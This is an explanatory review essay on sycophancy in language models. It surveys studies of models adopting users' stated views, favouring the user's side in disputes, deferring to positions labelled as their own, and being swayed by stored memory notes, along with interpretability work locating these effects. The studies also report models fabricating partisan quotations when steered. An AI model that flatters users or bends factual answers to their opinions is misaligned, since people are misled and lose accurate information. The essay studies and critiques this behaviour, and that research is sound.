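A model trained only to predict text has not been rewarded for winning approval, so when it agrees with the user, the agreement presumably comes from patterns in its training text. If a passage in that text opens with someone praising the free market and asking what to do about rents, the next paragraph probably often came from someone with a similar outlook. A model that predicts such text well would continue the passage with similar views.

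*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) provides some support for this. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, Tam found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the activity one way or the other along this direction changed how the model finished sentences. For example, it continued "Medicare for All would" with a claim about comprehensive coverage for every American when pushed one way, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. The model also made up quotations and attributed them to real politicians from the matching party.

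Tam interprets the direction as information about the user, but the experiment is better evidence that the model represents the politics of a text and can continue the text accordingly. The tweets came from politicians, and the prompts were unfinished sentences with no user in them.

A model might also continue a conversation as a supportive friend would. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user was probably looking for. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the descriptions. In a separate study, they found that human participants expected more objective information from an AI than from another person answering the same question. They suggest that models don't account for this difference because they learned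 from conversations between people.

Cheng and colleagues reduced this kind of sycophancy by altering the internal activity associated with the assumptions, which is evidence that the assumptions help cause it. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy they explain. The original study found a correlation of 0.62 between assuming that a user wanted emotional support and validating them. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the measurement on 300 requests for advice and found a correlation of 0.31 in the unaltered model, which means the assumption accounted for about a tenth of the variation in validation. The correlation disappeared in one of four altered versions of that model.

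### Treating the user's view as evidence

A user's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is a failure of the useful ability to update on new information, in which the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added a claim that one of the wrong options was right, and varied who made the claim.

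The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's option. We would expect roughly this pattern if models treat claims as evidence of varying quality.

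But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in seven older, smaller models, which agreed more with "I believe" than with "They believe". The user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on those models, though a sensible weighing of opinions would have favored a professor's over a beginner's. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

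*BASIL* (2025) uses a third party's belief as a control. Comparing the model's stated confidence when the prompt attributes a belief to the user with its confidence when the prompt attributes the same belief to a third party is a better measure of special treatment of the user than comparing it with a prompt that contains no belief.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please their reader. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim influenced the answers about equally in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models adjust each answer to whoever will read it. Preference training could still be a cause, because it could have left a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on the reader. Both versions also told the model that its score depended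 only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

If sycophancy and sensible updating share a cause, reducing one may reduce the other. On questions where the user's suggestion was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Telling models not to be sycophantic also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. In open-weight models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections.

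### What happens inside the network

Researchers often study what a model represents about its user with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. A language model processes text in successive steps called layers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic attributes with 100% accuracy before the later half of the layers, which might suggest that models form a representation of the user early in processing.

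*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises a problem with this kind of evidence. It re-examined probes that other researchers had trained in 2024 to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. A program that used only words and letter combinations, with no language model, did about as well. Both scored 0.98 for age, and for gender the probe scored 0.94 and the program 0.92. The probes may therefore have picked up traces of the user's wording. The model may still represent the user, but the probes' high accuracy doesn't establish that it does. A better test is to change the model's internal activity and check whether its answers change, as Cheng and colleagues did.

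*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for individual neurons involved in such inferences. In its test, a user mentions something like lifting weights, and the model fills in a biographical box about them. This can help find where an inference arises, but the task is rather artificial, since ordinary chats rarely force a model to state its inferences.

Researchers have better evidence on how a stated opinion changes an answer. Wang and colleagues estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give if it stopped at each of its 32 layers. The model showed no clear preference in the early layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, it began to favour the correct answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if the user had given a wrong one. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of what the model had learned.

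Their own measurements don't quite fit that description. People who agree out of politeness may know the right answer and keep it to themselves, but in this experiment a strong preference for the correct answer never formed once the user had stated an opinion, so there was apparently no settled answer to withhold.

Wang and colleagues' method can detect only information that already has the form of an answer. Chen and colleagues located the influence more precisely by taking the internal activity from a prompt without an opinion and inserting it, one layer at a time, into the same prompt with an opinion added. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. The opinion was therefore already present before retrieval and biased it.

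Attention heads, which move information between different parts of the text, carry the user's opinion. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described a wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

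When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the heads involved were mostly different. Several of them carried the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers think they suppress it so that another answer can replace it. Agreement can therefore arise early, when the user proposes an answer, or through something like an override, when the user doubts an answer the model has already given.

These findings concern factual questions in models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and models may handle opinions differently. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared conversations in which a model gave in to the user about a fact with ones in which it dropped a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. The internal directions for the two behaviors were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (a similarity of 0.84 on a scale from −1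 to 1) but nearly unrelated in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11). The mechanism that Chen and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore not explain how that model responds to a user's politics.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and tracked how strongly they leaned towards the user's wrong suggestion at the end of each sentence. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, internal activity predicted sycophancy 15.2 points better than the written text did, but in Falcon-H1R the text predicted it 8.7 points better. Reading the reasoning would therefore work well for Falcon-H1R but miss a good deal in the Llama model.

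### Answering without knowing who is asking

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model's answer shifts because of which side the user is on. They wrote 60 disputes between two parties, on matters such as an overhanging tree or a messy roommate. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full and asked the model to pick a side. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side".

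Both models tested favoured the user. For GPT-4.1, the log-odds of siding with a party were 9.34 higher on average when that party was the user, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. The average increase for Qwen2.5-7B was 16.10. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes.

This result is easier to explain by a habit of agreeing than by the model treating the user's view as evidence. Either roommate could have written to the chatbot, so the words "my side" are almost no evidence of who is right. The habit could come from ratings, from example answers or from human conversations in which people take a friend's side.

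Telling the models to be fair didn't solve the problem. Qwen remained strongly biased under every instruction. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic, with a difference of −5.94. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, researchers asked the models to answer as if they didn't know a person's race and gender. The instruction moved their answers further from the ones they gave when they really lacked this information. People similarly struggle to estimate what they would have thought before they learned something.

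Unlike a person, though, a model can put the question to a copy of itself that doesn't have the information. Christian and Mazor gave a copy the same dispute, with randomly chosen letters in place of "my" and "their", and then showed its verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%, which greatly reduced the bias.

The remaining bias arose because the models followed the verdict more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed it in 83% of these cases and 76% of the others, and Qwen in 94% and 89%. (Qwen's overall figure of 85% should lie between its two separate figures, so one of the figures may be wrong.) Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the words "my side" were still in the context window and kept influencing the answer, and the copy's verdict only partly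 offset them. A developer could avoid this by giving the user the copy's answer directly.

The remedy still depends on someone preparing the copy's prompt properly. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy about a dispute, they rarely did, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. Blinding also works only if the hidden information is irrelevant. For example, a copy that isn't told the user is a pharmacist can't give the user's warning more weight on that basis.

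### What developers ask models to adapt

Developers therefore have to decide which information about the user should affect an answer. OpenAI's Model Spec allows a model to acknowledge a user's stance but not to adopt it just to agree. The February 2025 version also includes default instructions that a user can override implicitly, through context or past conversations (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. In its summary of that version, OpenAI asks models to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback where appropriate, with objectivity as the default. The Decoder quotes a line from the Spec against acting like "a sponge that doles out praise".

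Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to put things compassionately, but not to mislead or flatter people. On contested political questions, Claude is meant to give balanced information and, by default, keep its own opinions to itself.

These rules are hardest to apply to emphasis. If a model tells a user who dislikes the air quality rules only about the compliance spending, and tells one who welcomes them only about the growth in investment, it is probably choosing facts to suit each user's opinion. Yet either answer could seem reasonable on its own.

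## Does a model's own answer change what it says next?

Suppose a model gives the user who dislikes the air quality rules an answer that covers only the compliance spending. The user then asks whether the county should keep the rules, and the model advises against it. If a person had given both answers, we might suspect that writing the first had changed their mind, but we would expect a language model's second answer to lean the same way even without such a change.

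The context window now holds the user's complaint and the model's first answer, and both push the second answer in the same direction. Pages that focus on a regulation's costs probably end by criticising it more often than praising it, so a first answer that focuses on costs should make criticism more likely in the second, even if someone other than the model wrote the first.

Researchers can separate these influences by editing the conversation before asking the second question, which they can't do with a person. If they delete the complaint and the second answer still leans further against the rules than it would in a fresh chat, the first answer must have contributed. If they keep the complaint but replace the first answer with a neutral one, any remaining shift comes from the complaint. They can also attribute the original first answer to the user or another program. If the shift then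 shrinks, it depended partly on who had supposedly written the answer.

Even an effect of authorship could come from text prediction. People usually stand by what they have said, so a program that predicts conversations well will tend to predict that a speaker stays consistent. But the effect would still be specific to the model's own answers, which makes it closer to what happens to people who write a description of Michael.

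### Essays about Putin

Psychologists have often found that people who agree to write an argument for a position they oppose move towards that position afterwards, mainly when they believe they chose to write the argument. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using essays about Vladimir Putin.

In their first experiment, the model wrote 50 essays favourable to Putin, 50 unfavourable ones and, for comparison, 50 about the normal distribution in statistics, each in a separate chat. The researchers told the model that it was free to choose which kind of essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task and asked for the model's "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. The model rated Putin on four seven-point scales, such as his overall leadership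 and his effect on Russia. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next.

On a standardised scale, the ratings averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after one about the normal distribution and −1.03 after an unfavourable essay. The favourable and unfavourable averages differed by 3.8 standard deviations, which Lehr and colleagues describe as far larger than the effects in human experiments.

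That comparison is misleading because the standard deviation in a human experiment reflects how much people differ from one another, while here it reflects how much one model's ratings vary when researchers repeat the same procedure. If a model gives nearly the same rating each time, even a small shift will amount to several standard deviations.

A request for a favourable essay might suggest that the user likes Putin, and the model might then rate him highly to please them. The instruction to disregard the essay was meant to prevent this, but the request remained in the context window. Christian and Mazor found that a model could keep favouring the user's side of a dispute however firmly they told it to be fair, so the request may still have influenced the ratings.

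Lehr and colleagues also accept that a model could give favourable ratings after writing a favourable essay simply because later text tends to match earlier text. They call this a context window effect and argue that it shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. So in their second experiment, which used 900 chats, they compared chats where they offered the model a choice of essay with chats where they ordered it to write one kind.

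| Average rating of Putin (standardised) | Model ordered to write the essay | Model told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an essay on the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an unfavourable essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between favourable and unfavourable | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Offering the model a choice widened the gap by about a third. In standard deviations, the gap grew from 3.23 to 4.18. Compared with ratings after the essays on the normal distribution, choice added 0.29 points to the effect of a favourable essay and 0.27 to that of an unfavourable one. Without that comparison, choice seems to matter less for the unfavourable essays, because it also slightly raised the ratings after the essays on the normal distribution. The researchers also had Claude 3.5 score the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were.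 Adjusting for these scores didn't noticeably reduce the effect of choice, so the model probably wasn't just writing better or more one-sided essays when it had a choice.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of the human sense of self, though they say that this is mimicry and not a sign of consciousness. Their figures give a reason for caution, because three quarters of the gap was there when the model was simply following an order, and people usually change their opinions little or not at all in that situation. The human theory therefore doesn't predict most of the change in GPT-4o's ratings.

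Writing an essay to order also differs from tuning a message to an audience. GPT-4o was asked for a slanted text, but it wasn't told about a reader who knew Putin and liked or disliked him. In the experiment by Kopietz and colleagues, people who described Michael favourably or unfavourably when instructed to showed no significant memory bias. The Cologne experiments are also evidence against cognitive dissonance as the cause of the saying-is-believing effect. So even if GPT-4o reproduced dissonance perfectly, we couldn't conclude that it would come to accept a description it had tuned to a user.

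### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object to treating the context window as a rival explanation. Everything in a chat works through the context window, so any effect of choice must too. They add that arbitrary changes to a prompt's wording or format can dramatically alter a model's output, and offering a choice also changes the wording.

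The two prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The offer mentioned both kinds of essay and included a reason for preferring one, while the order simply called for one kind. Lehr and colleagues would have a stronger case if the effect appeared across many differently worded offers and orders.

Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first experiment three times, with the model writing the essay in some chats and the user's message supplying it in others. They used the ordinary ChatGPT interface, then OpenAI's programming interface, and finally a single block of text with tags marking who had supposedly written each part. The model's ratings moved with the essay every time, including when the user had provided all the text.

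An essay can influence a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it, though the effect could still be larger when it did. Cummins and colleagues didn't test the effect of choice in their repetitions, because they repeated only the experiment in which every prompt offered the model a choice.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry from the start. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence from the repetitions. Both sides found that an essay in the context window changes the ratings, so the dispute is about whether writing or choosing the essay has any effect beyond that of reading it.

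A bare number is better than an essay for testing whether a model's own answer changes what it says next, because an essay contains arguments that might persuade the model no matter who wrote them.

### Positions labelled as the model's own

Wang and Koch tested self-attribution, which means presenting a position to a model as its own earlier judgment. They reused the moral dilemmas and the eight models from their study of how far away a view can be before models stop accepting it. One dilemma asks, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first.

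The researchers first recorded the answer each model usually gave, then asked again with an added line stating a different answer. The prompt for a model that usually answered 5 might include, "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other versions, the line attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant. The model had to give a number and justify it in a sentence or two.

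The table shows the share of trials in which each model adopted the planted position, meaning it gave that position a higher probability than its own usual answer. This test is fairly lenient, because a model that moved from its usual answer of 5 to 4 would still count as having adopted a planted 3 if it now gave 3 a higher probability than 5.

| Model | Called the model's own | Called the user's | Called another AI's |
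|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-4o adopted a position about five times as often when the prompt labelled it the model's own as when it was labelled another AI's. The position was the same number in both cases, and the prompt gave no reasons for it, so the difference must come from the label. No model adopted the user's position significantly more often than one labelled as its own. If models adopted positions only to agree with the user, we would expect the user's position to have the most influence. But a user who reminds a model of its previous answer may expect it to stick to that answer, so these results don't rule out a habit of doing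 what users seem to want.

Wang and Koch conclude that the label has a strong effect in older models and a much weaker effect in newer models. Within OpenAI's models, the drop is steep, from 91% in GPT-4o to 13% in GPT-5.4. The general claim is less certain because it depends on how they group the models. They count Phi-4 as an older model in their first study but as a newer model here, where it adopted only 18% of the positions labelled as its own. A model's age may matter less than how its developer trained it.

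The newer models adopted a position much more often when the added line was instead "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully." GPT-5.4 adopted the position in 85% of these trials, compared with 12% of the trials that called it the model's previous answer. The figures were 54% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 97% and 18% for Phi-4. Models may treat this request as a hint about which answer the user wants. GPT-4o, by contrast, responded more to a supposed previous answer (90%) than to the request to consider a position (76%).

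### How much depends on the word "your"?

The line about a previous answer contains both a command to take note and the word "your". To find out which mattered, Wang and Koch tested four models on 20 of the dilemmas with different versions of the line. The most neutral version mentioned only that "an earlier response" had been 3.

They pooled the results from the four models and found that removing "your" significantly reduced adoption, while removing "Note that" did not (p = .21). They conclude that the effect depends on "your". The results for Qwen-3.7-Max fit this conclusion, as it adopted the position in 36% of trials with "your" alone, 33% with the full wording and 10% with neither.

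It doesn't fit GPT-4o, the model with the largest effect of the four. GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of trials with the full wording, but only 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither, so the large effect depended on having both. This is less visible in the pooled test because GPT-4o contributed 31 trials with the full wording, compared with 120 from each of the other models. In GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the wording made little difference.

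If GPT-4o had a stable tendency to stand by its own judgments, the phrase "your previous answer" should have been enough to trigger it. The effect depended on "Note that", which suggests that GPT-4o was responding to a particular kind of sentence. Telling someone to note their previous answer sounds like a reminder to stay consistent, while merely mentioning the answer doesn't.

Labels can also affect models' judgments for reasons other than a preference for their own work. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), AI judges favoured writing labelled as human over writing labelled as AI-generated by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for human judges. The AI judges marked down work with the AI label whichever AI had produced it, whereas a general preference for things like themselves would have led them to favour it. The researchers suggest that the models absorbed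 a human prejudice against machine creativity. Models could also have absorbed from human writing the habit of standing by a previous answer.

### Do the adopted positions last?

After each of these trials, Wang and Koch gave the model a counterargument in favor of its usual answer. Models still preferred between 26% (GPT-4o) and 47% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the positions they had adopted, except Qwen-2.5, which still preferred 86%.

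They describe these commitments as remarkably durable and say the counterargument dislodges them in only a minority of cases. But their figures show that seven of the eight models gave up most of the positions they had adopted. Still, a quarter or more survived an argument for the answer the model would normally have given.

Wang and Koch also ran the test in a new prompt rather than continuing the earlier conversation. The prompt repeated the dilemma and the line with the planted position, then added the counterargument, but it left out the model's own justification from the previous step. The test therefore measured whether the influence of a repeated line withstood an argument, not whether the model stayed committed to a position because it had defended it. The line's label influenced whether a model adopted the position, but it made no detectable difference to whether an adopted position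 survived the counterargument. For GPT-4o, between 23% and 32% of adopted positions survived in each case, whether the line had called the 3 a previous answer or just a suggestion.

Wang and Koch's third study used a model's real first answer, in a discussion between four copies of the same model. One copy answered first, the other three argued for positions the researchers had assigned them, and the first copy then gave a final answer. The transcript marked its earlier answer with the word "you". When all three other copies disagreed with the first answer, the five more capable models gave that answer a probability below one half in 41.5% of trials. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 did so in 91.5%.

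Some of the models were most confident when one copy agreed with them and two disagreed. GPT-4o's confidence in its first answer rose by 0.27 in that case, but by only 0.13 when all three agreed. This looks like a person holding a position more firmly under pressure. But the researchers never hid the first answer or attributed it to another participant, so we can't tell whether the models resisted partly because they saw the answer marked as their own.

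### Remembering and justifying a choice

People tend to remember an option they chose as better than it was, and one they rejected as worse. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. As in the saying-is-believing effect, a person's own act slants their memory of information they already had.

In the 2025 conference paper *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted a memory experiment by Henkel and Mather (2007) for 17 language models. Each model chose between two options five times. Each option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or an "unidentified rattling sound". In the same conversation, the researchers then showed the model these features mixed with new ones and asked which option each belonged to.

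The descriptions were still in the context window, so a model could have looked up every answer. Most models still attributed positive features more accurately when those features belonged to the option the model had chosen. Larger models usually showed less bias than smaller ones in the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

The GPT models were more likely to assign both positive and negative features to the chosen option. People's bias favours what they chose, so these models' errors only partly resemble those of human memory. The models may make these errors because they name the chosen option again when stating their decision. The extra mention could make that option more prominent in the text, so the model connects more features with it.

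Zhuang and colleagues' second experiment didn't depend on recall. One AI agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features assigned at random. An evaluating agent then received both descriptions and the decision, and explained how the neutral features reflected on each candidate. GPT-4o scored these explanations from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). Most of the 19 models tested interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral features positively or neutrally, and all 19 interpreted the rejected candidate's negatively. In a similar task, 284 people averaged 2.11 for the option they chose and −2.17 for the one they rejected.

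The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people had made the choice themselves, while the evaluating agent had only read about one. If we learn that an employer rejected a candidate, we may reasonably suspect a problem with the candidate and interpret an ambiguous detail accordingly. The evaluating agent's explanations could reflect the same inference rather than a need to justify a choice.

The researchers then changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". The score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, widening the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Two thirds of the larger gap was there without the words "by you", which account for the rest. The published standard errors and significance tests for this comparison don't match, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Its direction agrees with what Wang and Koch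 found for GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max.

### Has the model changed its view?

If Armin's friend really comes to see Michael as reckless, that view should also affect questions and decisions that the original message didn't cover. The friend might refuse to lend Michael a car or advise someone against going sailing with him. We can't learn much about these wider effects from ratings of Putin collected straight after an essay about Putin.

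*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated opinions with their actions. For example, a model might state a view on veganism, then use a simulated booking tool to pick a restaurant. The researchers recorded opinions and actions before and after the model had debated a subject or read about it, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which position each action reflected.

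For the debates, they paired models from different developers and had them argue over 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to fulfil. For the reading, they gave the models texts of up to 80,000 words on political subjects and asked 51 survey questions. For the four models that did both, the table gives the share of cases in which the answer or action changed.

| Model | Opinion changed after debate | Action changed after debate | Opinion changed after reading | Action changed after reading |
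|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

Grok 4, which took part only in the reading tasks, changed its opinion in 27.2% of cases and its action in 23.3%. These percentages probably overstate the effect of the debates and texts, because they include any changes that would have happened if the researchers had just asked the same questions twice.

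The debates are a useful check on whether models tend to stick to what they have written. By the end, the context window held many paragraphs of a model's own arguments next to its opponent's. If a model's own words had a special influence on it, arguing should have made it less likely to change its opinion. But GPT-5 changed its stated opinion in more than half of the cases, and in 72.7% after another model tried for ten rounds to persuade it with facts. Some of these changes may have been improvements. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the unsafe requests and, according to Geng and colleagues, tended to convince its partner that they were harmful.

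Opinions and actions didn't always change together. In a test of one-sided persuasion, opinions shifted within the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. After doing its own research on a subject, GPT-5 changed its stated opinion in 1.7% of cases and its action in 9.9%. If a single underlying view had changed, we might expect the two measures to agree more closely. But the gap could also come from differences between the tasks, since a model choosing a restaurant has more to consider than whether it approves of eating meat.

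Geng and colleagues also tested which parts of a text caused the changes. For each survey question, they blacked out the sentences most closely related to it, up to 200 at a time, and gave the model the rest. Grok 4's answers still shifted in 90% of cases after it read conservative texts, the same rate as with the full texts. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%. This test used only ten questions and three conservative texts, so the DeepSeek figures represent only a handful of shifts.

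Grok 4's result suggests that a text can influence a model's answers to questions the text hardly discusses, which is one thing we would expect if the model's view had changed. But a model would also give conservative answers to those questions if it had picked up the outlook of a conservative book and was continuing in the same spirit. The texts also came from other writers, so the result doesn't show that a model's own answer can have such a wide effect.

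If a model's view has changed, the change should persist after a researcher removes the model's first answer or corrects the label, much as people can remember Michael in line with a description they no longer have in front of them. If the model is only rereading its first answer, the same words should have the same effect whoever wrote them, and the effect should stop when a researcher removes them. If it is deferring to a label, the effect should disappear when the researcher corrects the label. The researchers in these experiments never removed the model's own text and then asked again, and Geng and colleagues measured opinions and actions immediately after the debate or the reading.

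Rereading is the best-supported explanation of the second answer to the user who dislikes the air quality rules. If the user had reminded the model of its previous answer, GPT-4o might have leaned further, but the reminder would probably have had little effect on GPT-5.4.

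## Can the effect outlast the conversation?

A user who dislikes the air quality rules might close the chat and ask about them again two weeks later. Higgins and Rholes found that people's memory could still be biased two weeks later, although in the experiment by Pinelli and colleagues the bias was gone within a week. A language model starts a new chat with the same weights and an empty context window. Unless something carries the earlier conversation into the new one, the model will answer this user as it would answer a new user.

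The product might save notes about the user and add them to the new chat. The developer might retrain the model on users' ratings of earlier answers. Or the user might come back more convinced than before and say so.

### Saved memories

A typical memory system extracts short notes about the user from each chat and stores them. When the user starts another chat, the system inserts some of these notes into the context window.

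Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether an opinion a user expresses in one conversation changes a model's answer in the next. They used 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree and 398 multiple-choice questions about science and medicine. For each one, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view to an assistant. The researchers then asked a model the original question with no record of the conversation, with the full transcript, or with notes extracted by one of three commercial memory systems.

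The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions that it got right without any record.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral dilemmas | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full transcript | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On the moral dilemmas, the notes had a much larger effect than the whole transcript, even though Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the transcript and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. Kimi K2.5 switched in 69.8% with Mem0's notes.

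Users may want some of this from a memory feature. Someone who has explained their moral views and then asks about a dilemma might expect the model to take those views into account. But that doesn't justify adapting answers to the user when a question has an objective answer. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs such questions with stored beliefs that are clearly false or extreme. It describes models repeating the belief, flattering the user's identity or deferring to the user's claimed expertise, although the user didn't ask for an answer from their own point of view.

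Notes probably have more influence than a transcript partly because they can include the user's opinion but leave out the assistant's objection to it. Bensal and colleagues varied how the assistant responded in the earlier conversation and measured how often the later answer to a moral dilemma switched to the user's view.

| Record of the earlier chat | Assistant supported the user | Assistant objected | Assistant objected and user accepted the correction |
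|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 15.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Notes from Zep | 24.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| Notes from MemOS | 43.7% | 31.0% | 5.8% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 43.7% | 42.1% | 6.9% |

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had agreed with the user or argued against them. Mem0 kept the user's opinion but apparently not the assistant's answer. This differs from the saying-is-believing effect, which depends on the speaker's own message. The assistant's response mattered more with Zep and with the full transcript, but the simulated user may also have written differently to a supportive assistant, so the assistant's answers may not account for the whole difference.

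The way a product presents the notes also affects how often models switch. With a minimal prompt, models switched in 27.7% of cases with the notes and 12.6% with the full conversation. Presenting the full conversation as a set of memories raised the second rate to 21.4%.

Three changes to Mem0 reduced switching on the moral dilemmas. The rate fell from 41.0% to 26.5% when the prompt warned that memories might contain misconceptions, to 20.3% when the system also extracted notes from the assistant's messages, and to 12.8% when a prose summary of both sides replaced the notes. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so brevity alone doesn't explain the original effect. They also raised the model's score on a separate test of remembering long conversations from 73.6% to 75.7%. But the researchers had no way to update a summary when the user changed their mind, so summaries might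 work less well over many months.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students put their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no information about a student, with a student's whole chat history, or with a short profile that a language model had written from that history. The researchers counted the replies that didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

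| Model | Replies finding no fault, without context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of their effect. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models used more deferential and agreeable wording when they had access to memories, but its prompt also included instructions to act as the user's friend and be engaging, which may explain some of the difference.

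Chat histories can also make a model more lenient for reasons unrelated to the user. Jain and colleagues found that histories of impersonal, machine-written chats raised the rate by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The students' profiles weren't written with these conflicts in mind either, so the increases suggest that the models became more agreeable, not that a particular opinion carried over from an earlier chat.

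A second test came closer to that. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini suggested government policies on political topics, with and without a student's chat history, and the students rated how closely the answers reflected their own politics. On average, the history made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its answers were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing.

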